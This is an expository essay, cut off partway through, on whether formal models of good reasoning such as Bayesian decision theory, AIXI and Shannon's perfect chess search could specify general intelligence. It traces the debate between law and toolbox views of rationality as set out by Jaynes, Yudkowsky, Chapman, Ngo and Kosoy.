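# Whether formal models of good reasoning can specify general intelligence

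## What formal models of reasoning are, and what is asked of them

A formal model of reasoning is a mathematical statement of how a reasoner should form beliefs or choose actions. Probability theory is the best-known model of belief. Decision theory adds a model of choice, and the combination is usually called Bayesian decision theory, after Thomas Bayes, whose eighteenth-century theorem is central to it. Pierre-Simon Laplace first developed the ideas into a system, and Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently gave them their modern form in the 1920s and 1930s.

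The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts the uses of these models into evaluation, guidance and description. Game theorists use them for evaluation when they work out what perfectly rational players would do. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used Bayesian methods for guidance when they worked on the German Enigma code during the Second World War, and so did the analysts who located the wreckage of Air France 447 after it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Psychologists use formal models for description when they model how people see speed or distance.

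Some researchers have gone further and hoped that a complete mathematical theory of good reasoning might specify general intelligence, meaning the ability to figure things out and act effectively in more or less any domain. People have long argued about whether that hope is sound and whether any existing model comes close to fulfilling it.

### Belief as a number

Bayesians read a probability as a degree of belief. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 is fairly confident that it will rain. Frequentists instead read a probability as the limit of a frequency, such as the share of heads in an ever longer run of coin tosses. *Honesty in Inference*, in American Scientist, says this reading came to dominate statistics in the twentieth century. Frequentists have trouble putting a number on a presidential candidate's chances because nobody can rerun the election thousands of times,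 while Bayesians have no difficulty because the number only expresses how confident they are.

Degrees of belief count as probabilities if they satisfy three axioms. Every degree of belief lies between 0 and 1. Anything true in every possible case gets 1. When two possibilities exclude each other, the degree of belief that one or the other holds is the sum of the degrees of belief in each.

Bayes' rule governs how evidence should change a belief. Write $P(H)$ for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in (the prior), $P(E \mid H)$ for the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(H \mid E)$ for the probability of the hypothesis afterwards (the posterior). Then

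$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(E)}.$$

The denominator is a nuisance, since it is the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis. It cancels if one writes the same formula for "not H" and divides the first by the second:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other did.

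In the encyclopedia's example, a disease afflicts 2.5% of the population, and a blood test for it comes back positive for 95% of sick people and 5% of healthy people. John tests positive. His prior odds of having the disease are 2.5 to 97.5, or 1 to 39, and the likelihood ratio is 95 to 5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 39, a probability of about 33%, so John is probably healthy. If a second test also comes back positive, and its errors are independent of the first test's, multiplying by 19 again gives odds of 361 to 39, a probability of about 90%.

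John had to supply the two hypotheses, the base rate and the error rates himself, and Bayes' rule added one multiplication. Much of the dispute about Bayesian reasoning is over how much of the work the rule does and how much is left to the person using it.

### From belief to action

Decision theory adds utility, a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. (Utility need not track happiness: a person can prefer the fair outcome to the one they would enjoy.) The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

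$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(C_i\mid A)\,U(C_i).$$

On this theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone values a dry picnic at 10, a wet one at −5 and an afternoon at home at 4. With a 30% chance of rain, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so they should go. Above a 40% chance of rain, they should stay in. Economists rely heavily on this principle, although critics since the 1950s have doubted that it captures every rational attitude to risk.

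The Dutch book argument, due to Ramsey and de Finetti, is that beliefs should obey the probability axioms because anyone whose beliefs violate them can be offered a set of bets that they consider fair but that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain should consider 60 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for another that pays £1 if it does not. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and collect £1 whatever the weather. Some philosophers question whether being exposed to a sure loss always shows that a person is irrational.

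Cox's theorem supports the same conclusion without referring to money. It assumes that the plausibility of each statement is a single real number, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends in a fixed way on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A assuming B, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. The physicist Richard Cox showed that, given some technical conditions, any such system is ordinary probability up to a change of scale. Someone who denies that a belief's strength is a single number can still reject the first assumption.

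### What a program can compute

Two ideas from computer science come up often in this debate because a formula can be correct but useless to anyone who has to run it.

A function is computable if some program, meaning a finite list of instructions, returns the right output for every input after finitely many steps. The definition doesn't limit time or memory, so a program that needs a billion years still qualifies. Some well-defined functions are not computable. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Some formal models of reasoning are also uncomputable, including AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent.

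NP-completeness is about how much computation a problem requires. Suppose a host has a hundred guests, three large tables, and a list of pairs who refuse to share a table. Checking a proposed seating plan takes moments, but finding one that works can take far longer, since there are 3^100 candidates, roughly a 5 followed by 47 zeros. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates quickly into it. The seating problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. There are better approaches than trying every plan, but nobody has found one that stays fast in the worst cases, and most experts suspect that none exists.

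### From Jaynes to the internet

The idea that probability theory might be a theory of reasoning itself owes much to the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *Probability Theory* (2003), he begins with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is dishonest. He can't have deduced this, because the man might own the shop and have been walking home from a masquerade without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. But the policeman is reasoning well, and Jaynes wanted to find the rules for such reasoning. He took probability theory to be logic extended from certainty to degrees of plausibility, and he used Cox's theorem to argue that it was the only consistent extension. *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* tries to strengthen this argument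 with a new uniqueness theorem.

Jaynes presented these rules as the design of an imaginary robot. His reason for thinking in terms of machines was a talk on computers he had heard the mathematician John von Neumann give at Princeton in 1948. When someone in the audience objected that a machine can't think, von Neumann answered that if the objector described precisely what a machine could not do, he could always build one that did it. Jaynes concluded that the only real obstacle to building thinking machines is that we don't know exactly what thinking consists of, which comes close to saying that specifying intelligence would be most of the work of building it.

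He expected his own model, however, to reproduce only a few features of common sense, and he expected better models to replace it, as happens in physics. The robot's rules weigh hypotheses that somebody has already thought of, but in *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) he called conceiving the right hypothesis the highest form of creativity, far above mathematical skill.

From about 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky took up Jaynes's view in a series of blog essays, many of which became the founding texts of the forum LessWrong. In *Beautiful Probability* (2008), he compared Bayesian reasoning to the Carnot cycle, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics. A Carnot engine can't be put in a car, but no car engine can be more efficient than one, and an engineer who knows why has some idea where a real engine wastes energy. Yudkowsky held that, likewise, whatever approximation a reasoner uses "works to the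 extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". On this view, called the law view, one ideal governs all good reasoning, even where nobody can compute it. On the opposing toolbox view, good reasoning consists of many methods, each suited to some situations, with no single ideal behind them.

David Chapman, who had spent a dozen years in AI research before leaving the field, became the best-known critic of this school. He thought LessWrong was right about a good deal and badly oversold Bayes. Readers kept putting a question back to him: if not Bayesianism, then what? His 2013 essay "How to think real good", on his site Meaningness, is the reply, and the answer it gives is "all of human intellectual effort". Probability, he argued, is a small and mostly solved part of the business of working out what is true and what is effective. That whole business is "human-complete", his term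 for a task that takes every intellectual ability people have. We mostly have no idea how people do it, so the best anyone can offer for now is heuristics, rules of thumb that often work in particular kinds of situation. (Chapman separately disputes Jaynes's claim about logic, on the ground that Cox's theorem concerns only the simplest logical system.)

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, returned to the disagreement with the example of a maze. A walker with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the left-hand wall. That rule seldom gives the shortest route, but a shortest route still exists, and someone who keeps this in mind may invent a better rule. The essay also quotes Chapman, who suspected that the real crux was whether it is good to have a normative theory that nobody can achieve, even in principle. The maze example doesn't settle that question, because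 everyone agrees what distance is, but a critic can doubt that quality of reasoning can be measured as clearly.

### What the critics reject

Few of the critics object to Bayesian statistics, the practice of analysing data by putting priors on unknown quantities and updating them. It does have opponents, but they are mostly other statisticians, and their quarrel is a different one. Yudkowsky borrows an illustration of it from Jaynes. Two medical researchers each treat 100 patients and cure 70. One had planned all along to stop at 100; the other had planned to go on until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Under classical methods the two may have to report different levels of significance, because their experiments could have ended differently. For a Bayesian the plans make no difference. Under either plan, the data favour a true cure rate of 70% over one of 60% by

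$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.6}\right)^{70}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.4}\right)^{30}\approx 8.7,$$

because the stopping rule contributes the same factor to both likelihoods and drops out of the ratio.

A person can agree with the Bayesians about this and still reject strong Bayesianism, the view that all good inductive reasoning works to the extent that it approximates Bayesian reasoning. The AI researcher Richard Ngo does so explicitly in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). He doesn't dispute the statistical methods, but he rejects the idea that they define an ideal of rationality which should shape our thinking about humans and machines. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he makes a deeper objection to treating ideal reasoning as a matter of statements that are simply true or false. Even by LessWrong's own short definition of the law view, a person can use Bayes' theorem without holding that view.

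In "Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics", whose abstract circulated in the LessWrong debate, Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that the success of Bayesian statistics doesn't support the strong Bayesian philosophy, because practitioners also check their models against data and revise them, and those steps fall outside Bayesian updating. This is perhaps the most telling criticism, since Gelman is himself a leading Bayesian statistician.

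People also sometimes use "Bayesianism" to mean something much weaker. In *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* (2013), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended it against Chapman as the middle way between accepting only what one can prove and believing nothing. He recalled a fellow medical student who wanted to commit a patient to hospital if there was any chance that the man might kill himself, a rule that would commit everybody. Chapman replied that Bayesianism was extremely limited rather than wrong, and that the term was close to vacuous if it just meant being sensible about evidence. He seems right about the second point. The weak version is worth teaching, as the student's mistake suggests, but it gives no reason to think that all good reasoning has one mathematical form.

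### What is in dispute

A full account of good reasoning might be a specification of general intelligence, meaning a statement exact enough to determine whether any given system is generally intelligent. Or it might be only a standard, which ranks two results of reasoning without showing how to reach either, as "shorter is better" ranks two routes through a maze. Neither is necessarily a procedure, a set of steps that a reasoner with limited time and memory can carry out. People on both sides of the Bayesian debate confuse the three, which is partly why the debate is heated.

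Humans count as general reasoners, although no known formal method matches what they do. They don't follow the Bayesian rules closely. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that a randomly chosen number shifts people's numerical estimates towards it. Yet the same people run households and do science. When Chapman studied how a robot could plan a sequence of actions to achieve several goals at once, he found the formal problem to be NP-complete, while people seemed to act sensibly all day without trouble. Either people use some method that nobody has written down, or they are solving a different problem from the formal one.

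Even if formal models of reasoning cannot specify general intelligence, it matters what a partial model is useful for. Jaynes thought that a model of only a few features of common sense could still be a powerful extension of it. Unaided judgment may be enough to choose between two very different hypotheses, but he thought it helpless with 10,000 observations and a hundred hypotheses that differ only slightly. Alexander compares probability theory to grammar, which native speakers get by without until they try to learn a foreign language. Neither case covers someone who has no list of hypotheses yet and only a rough idea of the numbers, which is the position most people are in when they start on a hard problem.

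## Whether a full account of good reasoning would be a design for general intelligence

If someone completed the work Jaynes began and wrote an exact and complete account of good reasoning, an engineer who read it might still have no idea what to build. The account might only be a standard for judging reasoning, and people often know very well what would count as a good solution to a problem they can't solve.

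### Mazes and heat engines

Yudkowsky's maze is a useful example because it has a clear standard, the shortest path. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, he imagines that the maze's owner truthfully tells a walker that the right-hand turn at a junction is on the shortest path. A walker who has been keeping their left hand on the wall should turn left anyway. The left-hand rule works by following one connected wall to the exit, and someone who switches walls even once may circle an island of walls for ever. So acting on a true fact about the best path can leave someone worse off if they are following the best rule they can manage.

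Yudkowsky points out that shortness is a property of paths, while a tendency to produce short paths is a property of recipes. The walker might replace the left-hand rule with a phone app that counts steps and draws a map. The app is better because it produces shorter walks, which anyone can check with a tape measure without knowing how the app works.

The Carnot engine is a similar case in physics. An engine that takes in heat at temperature $T_h$ and gives off waste heat at temperature $T_c$ can turn at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of the heat into work. With steam at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, the limit is one half. Yudkowsky stresses that this limit is a fact before it is an ideal. It holds even if an engine's designers have never heard of Carnot or nobody has any use for it. But the formula doesn't explain how to build a useful engine. An engine can only reach the limit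 by running infinitely slowly, so a perfect Carnot engine delivers no power, and any engine that does must be less efficient.

On the law view, good reasoning has a limit of this kind. Yudkowsky himself lists several fair complaints about this view from people who hold the toolbox view. The shortest path may include a flight of stairs, which someone in a wheelchair can't use. A cyclist may get out sooner by a longer route. A more serious complaint is that people who believe in an ideal tend to mistake their current method for it. He describes a trader who assumes that mortgage securities behave independently and follow a bell curve, because this makes the mathematics neater. The trader then proves that the safest slice will almost never default, and brings down the firm.

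Yudkowsky grants that these things happen but denies that they are a reason to stop thinking about ideals. He seems right. Still, whether the shortest path through the maze is the best one depends on what the walker wants, which the maze's geometry doesn't determine.

### Perfect chess

Chess shows how far apart a complete solution and a usable one can be. In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, an essay about an automaton that the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting in America. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hidden in the box, but one of his arguments was that no pure machine could play chess, which he thought could be proved mathematically. He could imagine gears carrying out a calculation, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But no chess move follows necessarily from the position,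 and the opponent can do as he likes. Poe missed the idea that a machine could use the result of one operation to decide which operation comes next, which, as History of Information notes, later became known as conditional branching.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine would list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. (All games end, because the rules allow a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.) It would then work backwards from the final positions to find which moves force a win or at least a draw.

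Nobody can run this program. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give about 10^3 possibilities and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120. He wrote that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The time is in fact much longer, at 10^114 seconds, or about 3 × 10^106 years.

Shannon's search is an unbounded solution, a program that would solve the problem if computing power were unlimited. Such solutions are worth having because someone who can't describe one still has something to understand about the problem. Poe didn't know what kind of work playing chess involved, so a faster machine wouldn't have helped him. Shannon knew exactly what the work was but didn't have enough computing power to do it.

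In May 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper, IBM's computer Deep Blue used a practical version of the search to beat Garry Kasparov. According to the American Physical Society, this was the first time a reigning world champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the computer's speed as 200 million positions per second, roughly 200 times that of Shannon's imaginary machine. At that speed the exhaustive search would still take about 10^104 years, only two zeros fewer than on Shannon's machine.

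The rest of the progress came from the other half of Shannon's paper, which proposed looking only a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula. The formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with adjustments for things like weak pawns. Programmers then spent decades improving the formula and finding lines of play that a program can safely skip.

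Shannon also noticed that a perfect player does not distinguish easy wins from hard ones, as ordinary players must. To an unlimited intellect every position is won, drawn or lost, and a one-pawn lead that is just enough to win is as good as a mate on the next move. Two such players would end the game before the first move, by a draw or a resignation. A human player needs to know that winning is easy with an extra queen and hard with an extra pawn. The theory of perfect play is complete and correct, but it does not grade positions by how hard they are to win.

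### An argument about unreachable ideals

The exchange Yudkowsky reproduces between Chapman and defenders of the law view began on Twitter. Chapman had defined rationalism as any claim that there is an ultimate criterion for judging whether thinking and acting are correct or optimal, and he summed it up as a belief in "one weird trick". Julia Galef, a writer who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, thought this was inaccurate. In her view, there is one correct normative model in theory, but no single rule comes close to it in practice, and people can collect tricks that seem to bring them closer. Her example was taking more small risks, which probably raises the expected value of what most people do.

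Galef then quoted a paper that separates normative models from prescriptive ones, and Chapman answered that he hadn't met the distinction before and that it might be the key to the disagreement. The distinction comes from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, among others. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) explains that normative models are standards for evaluating judgments and decisions, and prescriptive models are designs for improving them. If psychologists ask people to guess a city's population, for example, the normative model is just the right answer. Baron notes that some normative models could be written as steps, such as the digit-by-digit method for subtraction, but that most in his field are not procedures.

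He also warns that a normative model can defeat itself when people use it as advice. The usual standard for decisions is expected utility, but calculating it takes time, which usually reduces utility. Someone who spends an afternoon working out which of two £10 kettles has the higher expected utility has already done badly by that standard. A short version of the standard can still help. For example, Baron suggests asking which option has the best outcome on the whole for everyone affected, which is often easy to answer and saves a longer argument.

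People sometimes confuse a standard for judging answers with a method of producing them. *Thinking and Deciding a chapter by chapter review*, a LessWrong post on Baron's textbook, describes normative models as what thinkers should do with infinite cognitive resources. But the standard for a guess about a city's population is the actual population, which anyone can check the guess against, not what an infinite mind would do. The description turns a standard into an unbounded solution, as does much of the talk about "ideal reasoners". One can believe that some answers are better than others without believing in a perfect reasoner who produces the best ones.

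Yudkowsky thinks the two sides misunderstand each other. People on the law side say the Bayesian update is optimal, and people on the toolbox side take this as advice to compute it in every situation. When people on the toolbox side recommend a method but add that it isn't the one true method, people on the law side suspect they don't believe in it. Baron's distinction clears up most of this misunderstanding. Galef and Chapman could agree on all practical advice and still disagree about whether a single normative model underlies it.

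### The argument in steps

The hope that a full account of good reasoning would specify general intelligence can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. For every problem there is a fact about what reasoning well consists in.
2. These facts can be stated formally, without leaving the hard part to the user.
3. Whatever meets the statement is generally intelligent.
4. So the statement specifies general intelligence.

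The conclusion does not follow even if all the premises are true. A specification must determine whether any given system is generally intelligent. The premises imply that any system that meets the statement of good reasoning is intelligent, but not that every intelligent system meets it. Humans are generally intelligent and would fail any plausible test of ideal reasoning, just as every chess grandmaster would fail a test of perfect play.

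A defender could say that systems are intelligent to the extent that they come close to the ideal. The account would then have to include a measure of closeness, and developing one could take most of the effort. A program that plays perfectly except that it always resigns on move ten follows Shannon's search in almost every position, but it never wins a long game. So as it stands, the argument can establish at most that the statement describes one thing that would be generally intelligent. Such a description would still be remarkable to have, because engineers could try to build towards it.

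### Is there always a fact about reasoning well?

The law view's best evidence for the first premise comes from probability. John, who has tested positive for a disease that 2.5% of people have, should give himself a probability of about 33% of having it. Suppose that he has to announce a probability $q$ and pays a penalty equal to the square of his error, which is $(1-q)^2$ if he is ill and $q^2$ if he is healthy. His expected penalty is

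$$0.33\,(1-q)^2+0.67\,q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.33$, where it comes to 0.22. If he ignores the test and says 2.5%, he should expect a penalty of 0.31. If he ignores how rare the disease is and says 95%, he should expect 0.61. No other number does better than 33%, whatever method John used to arrive at it. This is the sort of result Yudkowsky has in mind when he says that Bayesian updating is first a fact about which updates score best, and only then an ideal.

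"Expected" here means an average that John computes from his own prior, so the result shows only that he can't do better by his own estimate. In the example, his prior is the true rate of the disease, but for most questions nobody can look up such a number.

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a LessWrong post from 2025, bases its argument on this weakness. Bayesian arguments such as the Dutch book support coherence, meaning that a person's beliefs obey the probability axioms and change by Bayes' rule. The post argues that anyone designing an ideal reasoner would care more about consistency, which means getting ever closer to the truth as data accumulate, and calibration, which means that things the reasoner calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, although every coherent reasoner, even a badly wrong one, expects to be well calibrated.

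For example, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but someone is as confident that it is fair as if they had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. Under the standard Bayesian calculation, their probability of heads on the next toss is 54% after 10 tosses with 9 heads, 70% after 100 tosses with 90 heads, and 86% after 1,000 tosses with 900 heads. Someone who uses only the observed share of heads would estimate 90% at all three points. No set of bets would guarantee the Bayesian a loss, but the person who counts heads could expect to win money from them for a long time.

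The post then uses the Carnot analogy against its author. Carnot's engine works as an ideal in physics because nobody can build a more efficient one. But statisticians have methods that work very well and that no coherent prior produces. For example, no genuine prior yields exactly the estimate given by ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a straight line to data. Other methods guarantee calibration even with small amounts of data. The post suggests that if the Bayesian is sure to win only on coherence, then choosing the Bayesian as the ideal is like choosing the best engine by how much noise it makes.

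The post gives more credit to one Bayesian argument, which is based on the complete class theorems. These show that, under certain conditions, for any method of making decisions there is a Bayesian method that does at least as well whatever the truth turns out to be. But some very poor methods also can't be improved on in every case. One example is to ignore all the tosses of a coin and always say that it lands heads half the time. No other method can do better than this if the coin happens to be fair.

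In the comments, a practising Bayesian who defended the law view said that least squares is Bayesian for all practical purposes, since a very wide prior gives almost the same line, and that Bayesian thinking had been a good guide to finding models that work. Another defender asked why a prior that contained everything a person knew would be far from the truth. The post's author replied that it needn't be, but that nothing guarantees it will be close. The second commenter also suggested that there might be a deeper law that includes Bayesian reasoning as an imperfect special case, along with whatever the other statisticians have got right.

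This last suggestion is probably the best defence of the premise. But if Bayesian reasoning only approximates a law that nobody has stated yet, nobody can claim that we already have the account of good reasoning.

### Can the facts be stated simply?

A rule can look like a formal account without being one. For example, a chess theorist could let $G(m)$ stand for the ideal goodness of a move $m$ and tell players to choose the move with the highest $G$. The rule is true but useless, because a programmer wouldn't know how to write the line that computes $G$, however much computing power was available. Shannon's search leaves no step unspecified. The second premise requires an account of reasoning that is complete in the same way, and many defenders point to AIXI, which they believe meets this requirement even though no program can compute it exactly.

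Ngo doubts that any statement of this kind would be both simple and powerful. *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, dates his term for the opposing attitude, "realism about rationality", to September 2018. A realist thinks that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is central to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for it in terms of an animal's basic traits. A thick coat raises fitness in Siberia and lowers it in the Sahara, and the effect of every other trait also depends on the animal's surroundings and its other traits. Ngo thought that intelligence was probably more like fitness, partly because the examples we have, brains and neural networks, are so messy.

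Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of AI alignment, disputed the example, arguing that fitness has a good definition, roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, and that biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Particular organisms are complicated because each is an arbitrary point in a huge space of possible organisms. Similarly, fairly simple physics governs which shapes continents can take, though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy expected a theory of intelligence to be like that physics. It would cover possible minds in general, and human brains would be one particular case, as Africa's coastline is for the physics of continents.

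Ngo answered that one can equally well define intelligence as expected performance on a broad range of tasks. He had wanted a model of how intelligence works, and a criterion for measuring it doesn't provide one. He said that the mathematics of evolution is true but doesn't help anyone build better birds.

At this point Kosoy and Ngo are partly discussing different things. Kosoy has shown that a messy thing can have a simple standard, and Ngo that such a standard needn't lead to a design. For example, the definition of fitness as expected descendants is a short, exact standard, but a breeder who knew only this definition would not know where to begin.

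Kosoy argued that a theory would help with design. One argument was that people who build cars rely heavily on mechanics and thermodynamics, although cars are not simple. A better one was an analogy with cryptography. In the 1930s there was almost no theory of secret codes, though people had used them since antiquity, and a sceptic could have called the subject too messy for mathematics. Today cryptographers can show that many different systems are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true. The example shows that practical success without theory is weak evidence that no useful theory is possible. Intelligence may not turn out the same way, however, since many other messy subjects still lack such a theory.

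Kosoy also argued, more ambitiously, that rational thought is in a sense more fundamental than physics, because people use it to discover physics, and that fundamental things should have simple theories. This is much less convincing, because a tool for studying something can be more complicated than the thing being studied. Ngo pointed out that people use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics is far more complicated than the game.

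Ngo doubted that there was a neat theory to find. Issa Rice's wiki distinguishes this doubt from a worry it attributes to a researcher called Rohin, that even if researchers found such a theory, it might be too imprecise to build on. Programmers can ignore transistors because the theory connecting transistors to programs is so exact that errors don't accumulate between levels. A theory that is only roughly right can guide work on the things it describes directly, but probably not on systems several levels above them. Real AI systems would be that far above a mathematical theory of reasoning. Someone who accepts the second premise can share Rohin's worry, because it is about how useful the theory would be.

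### Blockhead

The third premise was that anything that meets the statement is generally intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that answers everything by looking it up in an enormous table. Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* describes a version whose table lists the best possible action for every sequence of inputs it could receive over a million years. During that time it acts exactly like an ideal superintelligent agent, but it never works anything out, and nobody would study it to learn how thinking is done.

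Shannon had described the same device for chess. He considered giving the machine a "dictionary" with the correct move for each of roughly 10^43 positions, and dismissed it as impractical. Blockhead's table is far bigger. If its only input were one yes-or-no signal per second, the number of possible input sequences after a million years would have more than nine trillion digits. Somebody also has to fill in the entries. In Shannon's dictionary they come from the exhaustive search or from a chess master, so all the thinking happens before the machine is switched on.

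Ngo concludes that an idealised version of a process can be a different kind of thing from the process itself, and he thinks this is true of ideal Bayesian reasoning. A reasoner who considers every possible way the world could be, and works out how each would unfold, is simulating universes. When people think, they do something else rather than a smaller amount of the same thing, and the two may look alike only in the infinite limit.

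The sharpest reply in the comments argued sarcastically that if we can't learn about a thing from something that matches it only in the limit, then engineers should give up linear approximations, computer scientists should stop classifying programs by how their running time grows on very large inputs, and physicists should abandon thermodynamics, which is exact only for infinitely many particles. Ngo conceded that limits are often extremely useful, but answered that this is a surprise each time and that people have to demonstrate it again in each new field. Physicists have done this for gases, but Ngo doesn't think anyone has done it for intelligence. The same critic, however, cited the many uses of Bayesian methods in robotics and machine learning, and psychological research in which human thinking looks approximately Bayesian. Another reader objected that simulating possible futures feels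 very much like thinking.

Whether Blockhead refutes the premise depends on what one means by general intelligence. If it is an ability to act effectively in more or less any domain, then Ngo's Blockhead has it for a million years and the premise still holds. If it requires reasoning, the premise is false, because a system could give all the right answers without reasoning. The first meaning seems more natural for a specification, which is supposed to settle what counts as general intelligence. But on that meaning, a formal account could specify general intelligence without being a design for it, because an engineer could in principle satisfy the specification with a lookup table, and it gives no hint of what to build instead.

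### One conditional, two conclusions

Both sides of the Bayesian debate assume, usually without saying so, that a full account of good reasoning would specify general intelligence. Enthusiasts add that we already have such an account, at least in outline. One comment on Ngo's essay, for instance, predicts that any good AI design would approach the ideal Bayesian reasoner as computing power grew without limit. On this view, engineers already know what they are aiming at and have to find an approximation that is practical to compute.

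Chapman reasons in the other direction. His 2013 essay, which opens under the heading *Thinking about thinking*, calls figuring things out "human complete" and says that the explanation of how people do it will certainly not be a simple piece of mathematics like Bayes' rule. If a full account of good reasoning would specify general intelligence, and no small formula can do that, then no small formula is a full account.

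Both arguments are valid. Each side's extra premise is the denial of the other's conclusion, so the conditional can't help anyone choose between them. Chapman's side needs an independent reason to think a small formula can't be enough. The term "human-complete" seems to supply one, and according to a footnote in the essay, the analogy is with NP-completeness.

Computer scientists call a quick translation of one problem into another a reduction, and the theory of NP-completeness relies on reductions. By analogy, a task would be human-complete if people can do it and every other human intellectual task can be quickly translated into it. Chapman doesn't say what the translation would be.

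Translating every intellectual task into "figuring out what is true and what is effective" is trivial, because every such task is already a case of figuring something out. Computer science has a similar example in the problem of deciding whether a given checking program would accept any input within a given number of steps, where the number is written as a row of tally marks. This problem is NP-complete almost by definition, because the problems in NP are just those that have a quick checking program, so nobody learns much from the fact. The theory became interesting in the early 1970s, when people found that quite specific problems, such as seating guests who dislike each other, were NP-complete as well.

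A more informative candidate would be a specific task, such as holding an unrestricted conversation. People can ask about almost any intellectual problem in conversation, so perhaps a machine that could answer well on every subject would have every human intellectual ability. But a reduction has to be easy. If translating a problem took as much intelligence as solving it, the translator could solve it directly, and the translation would show nothing about the task the problem was translated into. Chapman believes that putting a vague problem into a form that a formal method can handle is often most of the work. If he is right, many human problems can't be translated easily, and the analogy with NP-completeness fails because NP-completeness depends on easy reductions.

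A further difficulty seems more serious. NP-completeness concerns how long a program must run, not how long the program is. A few lines of code can try every possible seating plan, and Shannon's perfect chess player would fit on a page or two. Both programs are correct but far too slow to be practical. So even if figuring things out were complete in some exact sense, a small formula could still be an unbounded solution to it.

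Chapman could reply that he wants to know how people figure things out with the brains they have, not how an unbounded reasoner would. A good answer to that may well be long. A participant in the exchange between Ngo and Kosoy made this point with the example of matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps. A more complicated method takes about $n^{2.8}$, and much more complicated ones take about $n^{2.4}$. For matrices with a thousand rows, the counts are about a billion, 250 million and 16 million, ignoring constant factors (which are so large that the fastest methods on paper are useless in practice). More efficient algorithms aren't generally simpler, so an efficient reasoner may be much more complicated than an inefficient one.

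Kosoy replied that there would be a theory either way. There may be a best possible speed, and methods that approach it may be simple enough for mathematicians to find and analyse. Or there may be an endless series of faster and more complicated methods, and mathematicians could prove that the series is endless. Intelligence might be like either case. This is a fair defence of the claim that intelligence can be studied mathematically. In the second case, though, the theory would explain why nobody can write down a simple efficient reasoner, which is close to Chapman's point.

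Chapman's argument about what the formula has to work on is better than the one from human-completeness. Shannon chose chess partly because the problem is sharply defined, with fixed rules for moving and an unambiguous goal. His search could be short because the rules already defined the positions, the moves and what counts as winning. Someone trying to find out why a business is failing, or what causes an illness, starts without such definitions.

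## In what sense humans are general reasoners

Owners of failing businesses have no list of the possible causes, yet they often find the cause anyway. People handle so many problems like this that writers on AI usually treat humans as the one clear example of general intelligence. But "general" has at least three meanings, and humans aren't general in all of them.

A reasoner could be general in three senses. One with universal success would do well at every possible task. One with broad competence would do well across the tasks people care about, such as holding a conversation, running a household or learning a trade. An open-ended one could keep taking up new kinds of problem without limit. Adults have broad competence almost by definition, because people decide which tasks count. The claims that humans have universal success or are open-ended need more argument.

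### No free lunch

People usually rule out universal success by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. A small example uses the eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, and rules that predict the third bit from the first two. The rule "repeat the second bit" is right about 000, 011, 100 and 111. There are 16 possible rules, and each is right about exactly four of the eight strings. This is because each two-bit opening begins two strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

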